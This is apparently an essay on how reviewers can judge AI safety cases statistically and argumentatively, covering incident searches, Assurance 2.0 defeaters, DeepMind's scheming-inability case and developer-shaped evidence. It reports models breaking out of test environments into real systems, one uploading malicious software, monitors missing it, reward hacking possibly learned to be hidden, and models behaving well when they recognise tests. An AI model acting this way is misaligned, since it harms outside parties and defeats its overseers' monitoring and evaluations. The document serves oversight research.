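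Other statistical tests have the same weakness. A p-value is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if a hypothesis is true, and researchers usually reject the hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) explains that someone who checks the p-value after every observation, and stops as soon as it is low enough, is guaranteed to reject the hypothesis eventually, even if it is true.

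Littlewood and Wright's rule also lets the developer continue testing after each failure. They could defend it on Bayesian grounds, since a Bayesian conclusion depends on the test results and not on why testing stopped. But that defence is only as good as the reviewer's prior beliefs. If the developer chooses when to stop, the reviewer would be wise to want a guarantee that does not depend on those beliefs.

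Anytime-valid methods let a reviewer check the results after every conversation and stop testing whenever she likes. They treat a test as a series of bets. The reviewer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the model's failure rate is at least one in a million conversations. The odds are fair if the rate is exactly one in a million and unfavourable to her if it is higher, so she cannot expect to make money if the hypothesis is true. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that her money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. If it does reach $20, she can reject the hypothesis with the usual 5% error rate.

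Suppose she bets that the true rate is one in ten million. Each clean conversation increases her money by slightly less than one part in a million, and each failure divides it by ten. She reaches $20 after 3.3 million clean conversations, plus about 2.6 million more for each failure. A test of fixed length would have needed 3.0 million, so being able to stop at any time requires about 10% more testing if there are no failures.

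Zhou and colleagues extend the method to audits in which the tester chooses each new case based on earlier results. The tester looks for a "failure mode", a sizeable group of inputs on which the system performs below a set threshold. In one experiment, they used a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% on its worst category. An automated auditor that learned from each result concentrated its tests on the weak categories without being told which category each case belonged to. Across the experiments, auditors sometimes needed as few as 20 cases to show that a system had a failure mode.

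That figure should not encourage anyone trying to show that failures are rare. The failure modes in these experiments covered at least 5% of inputs, and proving that a system has a flaw takes far less evidence than proving that it has none. Auditors with a poor strategy will also pass flawed systems. When Zhou and colleagues gave a simulated system a weakness in chemistry, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed it. The pass was statistically correct, because the system had survived that particular audit, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the system was sound. The twenty chemists' failure to extract a recipe calls for the same caution. A reviewer can't apply the rule of three to it, because the chemists chose their questions to break the model.

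### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A developer can learn more from each test by recording how close the model came to failing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a tester can often estimate the chance that a prompt produces a dangerous reply without running it thousands of times, even when that chance is as low as 1 in 50,000. With such estimates for a few thousand prompts, the tester could fit a curve to the highest ones and forecast the highest among a billion prompts.

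Butler and Finelli met the same difficulty when they extended their straight lines. The forecast is sound only if untested prompts follow the same pattern as tested ones. If the model behaves dangerously only when it meets a particular phrase, and no test prompt comes near that phrase, the danger will not show up in the curve. Forecasts of this kind may well show that a model is more dangerous than its clean record suggests, but they are weaker evidence that it is safer.

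A developer also cannot substitute the model's own confidence for the missing tests. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that when a sample is too small to contain about one expected error, no method can detect miscalibration, a mismatch between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right. For a model that errs once in a million cases, detection therefore requires at least roughly a million cases with known answers. Choosing the cases cleverly makes the measurement more precise but does not remove this minimum. Asking a second model to grade the first without knowing the right answers does not help either, because in the worst case its estimate of the miscalibration will be badly wrong however many cases it grades.

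### Searching for incidents that have already happened

Reviewers also ask whether a model has already done something dangerous, and developers can look for evidence of this in old records. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems, Anthropic checked its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Models had broken into real systems in six of these runs, which made up three separate incidents. The models had been instructed to attack a fictional target and told that they had no internet access, but the misconfigured test environment gave them access.

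According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company's earlier search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million records for Claude to review. The new search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

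How reassuring this is depends on the search's detection rate, the chance that it finds an incident that occurred. The search found all four known incidents. A search with detection rate d would do that with probability d^4, which is 5% when d is 47%. So the 95% lower confidence limit on the detection rate is only about 47%, despite the 481 million records. At that rate, the search would miss all of four further incidents about one time in thirteen. If there were dozens more, it would almost certainly find at least one, provided that it had an independent chance of catching each.

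Even 47% is probably too high. Anthropic knew about all four incidents before it ran the second search, and if its staff designed the search with them in mind, finding them again proves little. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner and involved the same kind of configuration error. If they count as one case, the lower limit falls to 5%. The first search also missed a whole set of records together rather than individual records at random, and the second search could have missed another set with some other peculiarity in the same way.

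Anthropic also tested a separate monitor that it uses to review records of its models' work, and the results varied widely between incidents. The monitor flagged about half of one model's actions, but only about 1% of the actions of Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public library. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and when Anthropic removed this reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50% of its actions. A single detection rate for all incidents may therefore mean very little.

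A developer could measure detection much better by planting invented incidents of many kinds among the records, written by people who had no part in designing the search. If the search found all 59 of 59 planted incidents, the lower limit on its detection rate would be 95%. Without a test like this, a reviewer can't use a search that finds nothing to estimate how rare incidents are. METR (2026) scanned its own tests and reported that it had no evidence of any AI agent hacking an outside party. How much weight that result deserves depends on the scan's detection rate, which METR did not give.

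### Whether the tests resemble use

The two searches suggest very different failure rates. Six harmful runs out of 141,006 is one in about 23,500. The fourth incident added a seventh run, and seven out of 481 million is one in about 69 million. Neither is the rate at which Claude would act this way for a customer. Most of the 481 million records came from situations that gave the model no reason to attack anything, and most of the 141,006 runs came from tests without the fault behind the incidents. Anthropic later built a simulation with mixed signs of whether it was real and a task that the model could not complete within the rules. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Anthropic warned that it had designed the simulation to provoke such behaviour and did not know how often similar conditions arise in real use. Its checks before release had never included a cybersecurity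 exercise of this kind, and they did not reveal that the model would behave so badly.

Every calculation in this section that turns clean tests into a limit on failures in use assumes that the tests resemble that use, and this is the assumption that fails most often. The reactor engineers could justify it because the utility owned a simulator that both sides accepted as producing emergencies in realistic proportions. But Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that even for ordinary software, the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured at one site into a rate for another. The assumption is harder still to justify for a general-purpose AI model, because users keep inventing new uses, attackers look for inputs the developer did not try, and the model may behave differently when it is being tested.

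Passing more tests doesn't rule out failures in situations the tests leave out. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is of a kind the tests omit, and the model fails in every one of those. The developer could run three million tests without a failure and claim a failure rate below one in a million, when the true rate is one in 1,000. Rewording the same tests can also make the claimed rate too low. If a developer produced 10,000 test requests by rewording 50 originals, the reviewer may have little more than 50 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is then closer to 6% than to 0.03%.

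The reviewer can include this doubt in her calculation for the example release. After three million clean conversations, she put the chance that the model was unsafe at 0.55%. Suppose she also thinks there is a 10% chance that the tests missed the dangerous kind of conversation, so that even an unsafe model would have passed. The chance that the model is unsafe then rises to about 1.6%, above her 1% standard. Even an unlimited number of clean results from the same kind of test would lower the figure only to about 1.1%. To lower it further, she would have to find out whether the tests cover the ways people will use the model.

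## Checking the argument for doubts that could overturn it

A reviewer has to check by reasoning whether the developer's tests resemble real use, because more clean results cannot establish this step in the developer's argument. She first defines the words in the claim, because nobody can check whether a model will cause "serious harm" without knowing which harms are serious. Then she asks whether each step follows from the one before. She writes down every specific doubt she has that, if sound, would undermine a claim or a step. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. The developer has to answer each defeater, or someone has to accept it openly as a remaining risk.

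### How an argument can fail

Bloomfield and Rushby built a method called Assurance 2.0 around this kind of checking. Its main requirement is that the smaller claims in a case together guarantee the larger claim they support. If they only make the larger claim likely, the developer has left out an assumption and should add it as a separate claim.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an invented example. A company promises to take its model offline within seven days if a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack appears. It makes three supporting claims: its monitoring will detect any new kind of attack within one day, its staff will revise the safety case within five more, and its managers will shut the model down within one day after that. These times add up to seven days, but the promise does not follow from the three claims,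 because the company could lose time between stages. It has to add a fourth claim, that each stage starts as soon as the last one ends. A reviewer can then ask whether that would be true over a holiday weekend.

She could also raise a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the one-day detection claim is false, by pointing out that hackers have sometimes exploited a flaw for a long time before anyone noticed. If the company's evidence for a fast shutdown is a drill that nobody properly recorded, she has an undermining defeater, because the evidence itself is poor. Even a perfect drill might prove little, since managers lose no revenue by shutting down a model in a drill. This is an undercutting defeater, a doubt about whether good evidence really supports the claim. Undercutting defeaters are probably the easiest to miss, because everything the developer reported is true.

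Bloomfield and Rushby guard against them by asking developers to state what they measured separately from what they conclude from it. For the chat model, "the filter stopped all 10,000 test requests" is a measurement, and "the filter will stop nearly all requests from real poisoners" is a conclusion. In their view, AI evaluation still lacks the theories that would justify drawing such a conclusion from such a measurement.

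### Using "no credible doubt" as a stopping rule

Under Assurance 2.0, a reviewer can accept a case once she is confident that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". Someone must have refuted every defeater or accepted it as a residual risk, and the accepted risks must be negligible. This criterion determines both when she can stop checking and whether she can accept the case, but she must still judge which doubts are credible and which could change the decision.

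The reviewer can answer the first question with her own standard. In the example release, she will accept up to a 1% chance that the model is unsafe, and she currently puts it at 0.5%. Suppose she has a doubt that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and, if right, means the model is certainly unsafe. That raises her figure to about 0.6%, so she can record the doubt and move on. Six such doubts would raise it to about 1.1%, and she would have to refuse. She therefore can't dismiss each doubt separately as too small to matter.

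Credibility is harder to define precisely. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether "we" can conceive of any new information that would change our judgement, and the answer depends on who is trying. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, calls for a search thorough enough to persuade the stakeholders. The developer's staff are poor judges of this, because they are trying to show that the model is safe. Barrett and colleagues compare them to defence lawyers, who need not be impartial so long as a prosecutor argues the other side. They recommend that the team that wrote the case challenge it first, then colleagues who had no part in it, and then outsiders. Outsiders sometimes find what insiders have missed, as on one missile-defence project where external reviewers discovered that the system might launch by accident.

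Since the developer has to prove its case, the reviewer should probably have the last word on which doubts are credible. She could abuse that power by inventing endless doubts, so she should have to give a reason for each one, and anyone who dismisses a doubt should have to give a reason too. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording these reasons and the assumptions behind them. Suppose the chat model's developer dismisses the worry that people will make forbidden requests in French, because the website accepts only English. If the website later adds French, a reviewer who can read that reason will know to reopen the question.

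The rule also gives no guidance on how long to search. A reviewer who runs out of ideas after one afternoon has no credible doubts left, and so satisfies it. One remedy is to have two people search separately and compare their lists. Suppose the first finds 12 defeaters, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second person found two-thirds of the first person's defeaters. If her 10 are also two-thirds of all the defeaters, the total is about 15. Together they found 14, so perhaps one is missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. The estimate will usually be too low, because a flaw that is hard for one person to see is often hard for the other as well.

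Counting the defeaters a developer has resolved is less useful. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe a proposal to express confidence as the number of defeaters resolved out of the total. A developer who has resolved 8 out of 10 could add five trivial defeaters, resolve them all and report 13 out of 15, with the original two still unresolved.

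Diemert and colleagues report that engineers also disagree about whether answering a defeater should make a reviewer more confident than she was before it came up. That depends on whether her earlier estimate allowed for flaws she had not thought of. If her 0.5% included such an allowance, ruling out a flaw should lower the figure. If she had assumed the argument was sound, answering the defeater only returns the figure to 0.5%.

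### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In April 2026 a team led by Stephen Barrett, who had also led the 2025 paper, published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), which applied Assurance 2.0 to a real AI safety case. In that case, published in May 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind reasoned that to do severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth to match the most skilled humans and "situational awareness", a basic grasp of what it is and where it is working. It ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded from the results that the model could not cause such harm.

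Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Some had never worked on safety cases before. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company.

After studying the method, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not simply agree with one another. The team then tried to establish what the case covered and which decision it supported. Because DeepMind had published no full description of the system, the reviewers wrote their own and listed ways the system could cause harm. Two reviewers took separate halves of the argument, looked for defeaters to every claim and step, and criticised each other's lists. Others weighed the test results and searched for counterexamples.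 Finally, the team wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the case did not justify its conclusion.

The reviewers' first problem was that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", a term in its main claim. In another paper, DeepMind had described it as harm serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a threshold to check the claim, so they chose more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything.

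One of DeepMind's supporting claims was that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. From this, DeepMind inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found two counterexamples, neither of which required any skill at deception. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

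CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, which lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the threshold for severe harm. DeepMind's supporting claim made no exception for accidents, so it would not be enough for DeepMind to reply that both disasters were accidents and its case was about deliberate harm. A developer who wants such an exception has to write it into the claim and defend it.

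The reviewers listed twenty defeaters, or doubts that could overturn the argument, and DeepMind had already named half of them in its paper. For example, it had acknowledged that AI agents act faster than people and may get weaker oversight than employees do. DeepMind still expected the case to hold for the near future, but it didn't estimate these risks or explain why they were acceptable, so the case is unfinished under Assurance 2.0.

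Two reviewers also tried to weigh the test results formally using likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable a result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They graded the evidence in words and reported no numbers, because numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were variations on one task. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tests, and only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use.

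The two reviewers found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they wrote that its outputs "were not directly useful" and recommended it only if time permits. This is unsurprising because they mainly doubted whether the tests resembled real use, and nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio without first taking a view on that.

The team concluded that the case had important gaps, given how much harm was at stake. It did not conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and it attributed the gaps more to the state of the field than to DeepMind. The review appeared eleven months after the case, too late to affect the decision, because DeepMind had limited the case to the model's immediate successors within four months.

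The review is weaker evidence that Assurance 2.0 itself works. Bloomfield, who helped invent the method, co-wrote the review, and nobody reviewed the same case without the method for comparison. The reviewers later found from their notes that they had already spotted many of the main problems on their first reading, although they had spent the previous week studying the method.

Those early notes also suggest that refusing a case can take far less work than accepting one. A reviewer can withhold acceptance because of one serious unanswered defeater, but can't accept the case until all of them are answered. The reviewers wrote that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case quickly and asked DeepMind for the missing information before going further. Any reviewer who can send a case back should probably do that.

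### Combining confidence in the parts

A reviewer who is nearly sure of every part of an argument may still be far from sure of the whole. If the parts are independent, the chance that all of them are true is the product of their separate chances. If she does not know how the parts are related, she can add up the chances that each part is false. The chance that at least one part is false is never more than that sum.

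In the 2025 paper, Barrett and colleagues applied both calculations to the promise to shut a model down within seven days. They counted seven parts: the three claims about the stages, an assumption linking each claim to its evidence, and the assumption that the company loses no time between stages. For illustration, they put the three claims at 60%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to 43%. Including the four assumptions lowered confidence in the whole to about 20%. The doubts about the seven parts added up to more than 100%, so the second method could not guarantee any confidence in the whole.

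To be 95% sure of the whole argument, a reviewer would have to be about 99.3% sure of each of the seven parts. The requirement rises quickly for longer arguments and stricter standards:

| Parts in the argument | Confidence needed in each part to be 95% sure of the whole | To be 99% sure of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 99.86% |
| 30 | 99.83% | 99.97% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 99.99% |

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such totals mean little in absolute terms. They recommend using them to compare two versions of an argument or to see which part most needs work. Their caution is justified, because the numbers that go in are guesses, and a developer who splits one vague step into five clear ones has five doubts to count instead of one and may get a lower score for a better argument. The parts are also seldom independent, since one team with one budget may run the monitoring, the revision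 and the shutdown. If three parts are each 90% certain and would all fail for the same reason, the reviewer should be 90% sure of all three, but multiplying gives 73%.

Engineers mostly share this distrust. Diemert and colleagues used their own contacts to recruit and interview 19 people who had worked on real safety or security cases. Most relied on reviews, defeaters and checklists. Thirteen had a bad opinion of numerical methods, and only one had a good opinion. Earlier, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the worked examples published by inventors of such methods, and mostly failed or got implausible results. *Defeater Cards* adds that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

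In their 2025 paper, Barrett and colleagues hoped to make the guesses less arbitrary by having language models produce them. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own until they roughly agree. They replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which played 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst.

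The team first asked this panel 100 yes-or-no questions about events after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated (closer to how often the events happened) than those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The team then asked about eight defeaters to a safety case for cyber risk. The panel judged seven of them 62% to 73% likely to hold, and the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around its training, only 19% likely. Over ten repetitions of the whole procedure, the answers typically varied by four to seven percentage points.

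That consistency makes the figures reproducible, but it is little evidence that they are right. Fifty instances of one model share its training and its mistakes whatever roles they play, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people. Good calibration is also a weak test of a forecaster. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. And every question in the trial had a known answer, whereas we may never find out whether serious cyberattacks are going undisclosed. A reviewer would do better to ask such a panel for doubts she has missed than for probabilities she has no way to check, since she can investigate the doubts herself.

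### The limit set by flawed arguments

Even a perfect calculation of this kind would only give the chance that the argument is sound. The claim could still be true if the argument were not, since people often reach true conclusions by bad reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for both possibilities. Write X for a catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

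P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) means the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. A report that puts a risk at one in a million gives only P(X | A). The reader has to supply the rest.

Suppose the report puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.99 × 0.000001, or just under one in a million. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The total risk is therefore about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the reported figure. The developer cannot lower it much by refining the analysis. If better modelling cut the reported risk to one in a billion, the total would still be about one in ten thousand.

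A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get, and a paper can contain a serious flaw without being retracted. They advise checking the theory, the model and the calculations separately. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left one particle's contribution out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they predicted. In DeepMind's case, the reviewers' doubts were mostly about the theory of what severe harm requires and about whether the tests represented real use, and rechecking the scores would not have settled either doubt.

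Ord and colleagues' main example comes from particle physics. Physicists had calculated that a collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the calculated limit on the risk.

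The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a flaw in its safety argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived similar collisions in nature, but nobody would be here to notice if it had not. When the researchers corrected the argument, they found that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the collider was apparently safe despite the flaw. A reviewer who finds a flaw therefore still has to ask how likely disaster is given that flaw.

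The same calculation could change the verdict on the example release. Suppose the reviewer's 0.5% assumed that the developer's argument was sound. She now thinks there is a 4% chance that it is flawed, in which case she would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 25%. Her overall figure becomes

0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 25% = 1.48%,

which is above her 1% standard. She could accept only if further checking brought the chance of a flaw down to about 2%.

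A second argument would help more, if it would not fail for the same reasons as the first. Even one with a 10% chance of being flawed would cut the chance that both are flawed to 0.4%, and her overall figure to about 0.6%. Physicists made two arguments that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. The first was that any black holes would evaporate, and the second was that even stable ones would grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. DeepMind's case also had two arguments, and it needed only one to hold, because the model would be safe if it lacked either of two abilities. But according to Barrett and colleagues, the tests for both abilities mainly examined the model by itself, without the tools and memory it might have in use, so one flaw could weaken both arguments.

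If the stated risk is 30%, a flaw in the argument could mean that the true risk is higher or lower. If the stated risk is one in a million, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower, because the figure is already close to zero. Some worry that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a mechanism by which it could, so refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. This reply doesn't carry over to powerful AI models, because people can describe plausible mechanisms by which one could cause a catastrophe.

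A more serious difficulty is that the chance of disaster given a flaw is usually a guess. Ord and colleagues concede that hardly anyone would know what value to use for the Large Hadron Collider. If the reviewer of the example release had chosen 1% instead of 25%, her overall figure would have been 0.52% and she would have accepted. She should at least publish the number she used, since her decision may depend on it.

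### Whether the claims are precise enough to check

This work is wasted if the developer has not made a claim that anyone can check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies mostly have not made such claims, at least about the risk of humanity losing control of AI. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She wrote in September that companies' claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

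She therefore considers talk of outside verification premature. She argues that companies should first produce much more evidence, and that outsiders should investigate the open questions themselves, as scientists would. In her view, as much of that evidence as possible should be public, so that readers can form their own views and tell rigorous evaluators from lenient ones. Ryan Greenblatt had similarly argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence, if the developer starts it early enough.

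The DeepMind review gives Cotra a good deal of support. DeepMind's case was more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model, but the reviewers still had to define its central term. They spent much of their time on things they thought DeepMind should have provided, such as a description of the system. The review produced no new measurements of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

But they could still learn something from imprecise claims. The claim about human oversight was definite enough for the CrowdStrike failure to count against it. For several defeaters, they could also specify the evidence that would answer them, such as records of how well human reviewers and automatic monitors perform under realistic conditions, or tests of the whole system instead of the model alone. Someone who gathered evidence without first studying the argument might easily have run more tests of the kind DeepMind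 had already run.

It therefore makes sense to read the argument quickly, gather the evidence it lacks, and leave detailed verification until its claims are precise enough to check. A reviewer who can block a release doesn't have to wait for better claims, because she can refuse a case that is too vague to check. One who can only publish an opinion may do more good by gathering evidence, as Cotra proposes, if the developer gives her the access she needs.

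## Discounting evidence the developer or the model has shaped

Even inside the company, a reviewer mostly sees what the developer shows her, and some of it would look just as good if the model were dangerous. The likelihood ratio tells her how much such evidence is worth. Write q for the probability that she would see the same reassuring evidence if the model were unsafe, and s for the probability that she would see it if the model were safe. By Bayes' rule,

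new odds of being unsafe = old odds × q/s.

Since s can't be more than 1, the evidence can cut the odds by at most a factor of 1/q.

Suppose she starts with a 2% chance that the model is unsafe, which is odds of 2 to 98. If q is one half, the odds fall at best to 1 to 98, or a chance of about 1.01%, which narrowly misses the 1% standard in the example release. A longer body of evidence doesn't improve this limit if the developer of an unsafe model would have had an even chance of producing all of it.

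| q | Largest possible cut in the odds | Lowest figure that a 2% chance can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2% |
| 1/2 | 2 times | 1.0% |
| 1/5 | 5 times | 0.41% |
| 1/10 | 10 times | 0.20% |
| 1/100 | 100 times | 0.02% |

Because of the same limit, no number of clean results could bring her estimate below about 1.1% when she thought there was a 10% chance that the tests had missed the dangerous kind of conversation.

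Several pieces of evidence can justify more confidence than one, but only if they would not all be misleading for the same reason. Ten independent documents, each with a one-half chance (q) of looking clean despite a problem, could cut the odds of a problem by a factor of 1,024. If there is a one-in-five chance that a single misunderstanding at the company would make all ten look clean, they can cut the odds by no more than a factor of five. Even if nobody lies, q can be high, because an engineer who sincerely believes something false about the training gives the same answer as one who knows it to be true.

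### How a developer can raise q

The simplest way for a developer to shape the evidence is to choose which results to show. Suppose a test catches an unsafe model four times in five and always passes a safe one. If the developer runs it once and must report the result, q, the chance that an unsafe model passes, is 20%, and a clean result lowers a 2% chance that the model is unsafe to 0.41%. If the developer instead runs five different, independent tests of this quality and publishes one clean result, an unsafe model has a 67% chance of passing at least one, so the published result lowers the 2% only to about 1.4%. Had the developer promised in advance to report all five, five clean results would have cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of more than 3,000.

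Training against a test can make its result worthless even if no one hides anything. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) discusses an example from Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 model secretly acting in ways that led to a catastrophe. During training, Anthropic had penalised the model whenever it caught it "reward hacking", which means getting a high score by some trick instead of doing the task. That could have taught the model to stop cheating or to cheat more carefully. Anthropic pointed out that the model's mentions of cheating in its written reasoning had fallen at the same rate as the cheating in its code. METR was unconvinced, because it isn't obvious what rate to expect from a model that was learning to hide its cheating. If a model that had stopped cheating and one that had learned to hide it were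 equally likely to produce this pattern, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the pattern would not be evidence for either.

The developer also decides how to word its claims and questions. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, and METR objected that the claim did not specify how complex. A model might need only very simple reasoning to conceal a bad motive. Similarly, if a company asks its staff whether the model has replaced any researchers, everyone can truthfully answer no, even if the model has doubled how fast they work. Readers therefore need to see the questions as well as the answers. METR noted that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gave readers only a summary of the staff survey it relied on.

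### What silence reveals

A reader can try to counter selective reporting by assuming the worst about anything the developer leaves out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that this can work well.

Suppose sellers have products with quality scores from 1 to 10. Each seller knows its own score and can prove it or keep quiet, but cannot lie. If everyone keeps quiet, buyers assume an average product, about 5.5. That undervalues the seller with a 10, so it publishes its score. The average among the silent sellers drops to 5, so the seller with a 9 publishes too, then the seller with an 8, and so on. Only the seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers can infer its score from its silence. Sceptical buyers therefore learn every score even if no law requires disclosure.

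The result needs several conditions, and AI safety cases don't meet most of them. One is that buyers know the seller has a score, but outsiders often don't know which tests a developer has run. Suppose 5% of models are unsafe, half of all developers have run a certain perfect test, and those with a clean result publish it. If readers knew that every developer had run the test, silence would prove that a model was unsafe. But because most of the silent developers haven't run it, silence raises the chance that a model is unsafe only from 5% to about 9.5%.

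Disclosure also has to do the seller no harm. An AI developer can often truthfully say that publishing a result would help its competitors or people planning attacks, so even a developer with good results may withhold them. And the audience has to be able to act on its suspicions. A buyer can refuse to buy, but someone who reads a risk report on a company's website usually has no say in whether the model is released.

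A reviewer with the power to refuse can restore some of these conditions. Before the developer runs any tests, she can publish a list of the results she expects, and count a missing item as a failure unless the developer gives a reason she can check. METR's 2025 "assurance checklist" was a partial version of this. METR wrote a set of statements and asked Anthropic to confirm them or not. One statement was that Anthropic knew nothing else about the model that researchers would consider essential for judging its dangerous abilities. A company that left something important out would then have had to make a false statement rather than just keep quiet.

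### Why the reviewer should choose what to check

Suppose a developer keeps records of 1,000 tasks that its model carried out, and 50 of them show dangerous behaviour if the model is unsafe. A reviewer who draws 60 records at random has only about a 4% chance of missing all 50. Sixty clean records therefore cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of about 24. If the developer instead picks 60 records it knows are clean, an unsafe model is certain to pass, and the reviewer learns nothing from reading them about whether the model is safe.

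An honest developer's selection is worth more than that, but still less than a random one, because its staff will probably pick tasks they understand and remember as going well. A developer that expects a random draw also has to get all 1,000 records in order beforehand, instead of only the 60 it would have chosen.

Random sampling is poor at finding a single bad record. If only one of the 1,000 shows dangerous behaviour, 60 random draws have a 6% chance of finding it, and the reviewer would do better to search the records she has reason to suspect. She also needs a complete list to draw from. Anthropic missed a whole set of runs in its first search for cybersecurity incidents, and a reviewer who sampled from its list at the time would have missed them too. She could compare the list with records that are hard to remove entries from, such as the company's computing bills.

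The same reasoning applies to interviews with employees. After Anthropic filled in the checklist, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic appealed for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff in private. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and that person's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. If the answers had been wrong, one employee might easily not have known. If each employee had an even chance of exposing a false answer, a single interview would have a q of one half, and five independent interviews would have a q of about 3%.

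OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with METR goes further. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR will set its own priorities and sample records of the model's work and saved versions of the model from different points in the run. OpenAI chose which run METR would study, but it would be hard to manipulate which run is the largest. The findings will be weaker evidence about smaller runs.

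### Models that recognise tests

The model may also affect the evidence. If an unsafe model can recognise a type of test four times in five, and behaves well whenever it does, then q, the chance that an unsafe model passes, is at least 80%. Passing can then lower a 2% chance that the model is unsafe only to about 1.6%. Repeating the test won't help much if the model can recognise it by the same clues each time.

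Recent models show signs of recognising tests. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. A developer can count how often a model mentions this in its reasoning, but METR warned in 2025 that the count may be too low. It thought Opus 4 might have learned in training to tell a test from real use without reasoning about it. METR therefore thought Anthropic had overstated how confidently it could rule this out, though it was less worried because the model's abilities were limited.

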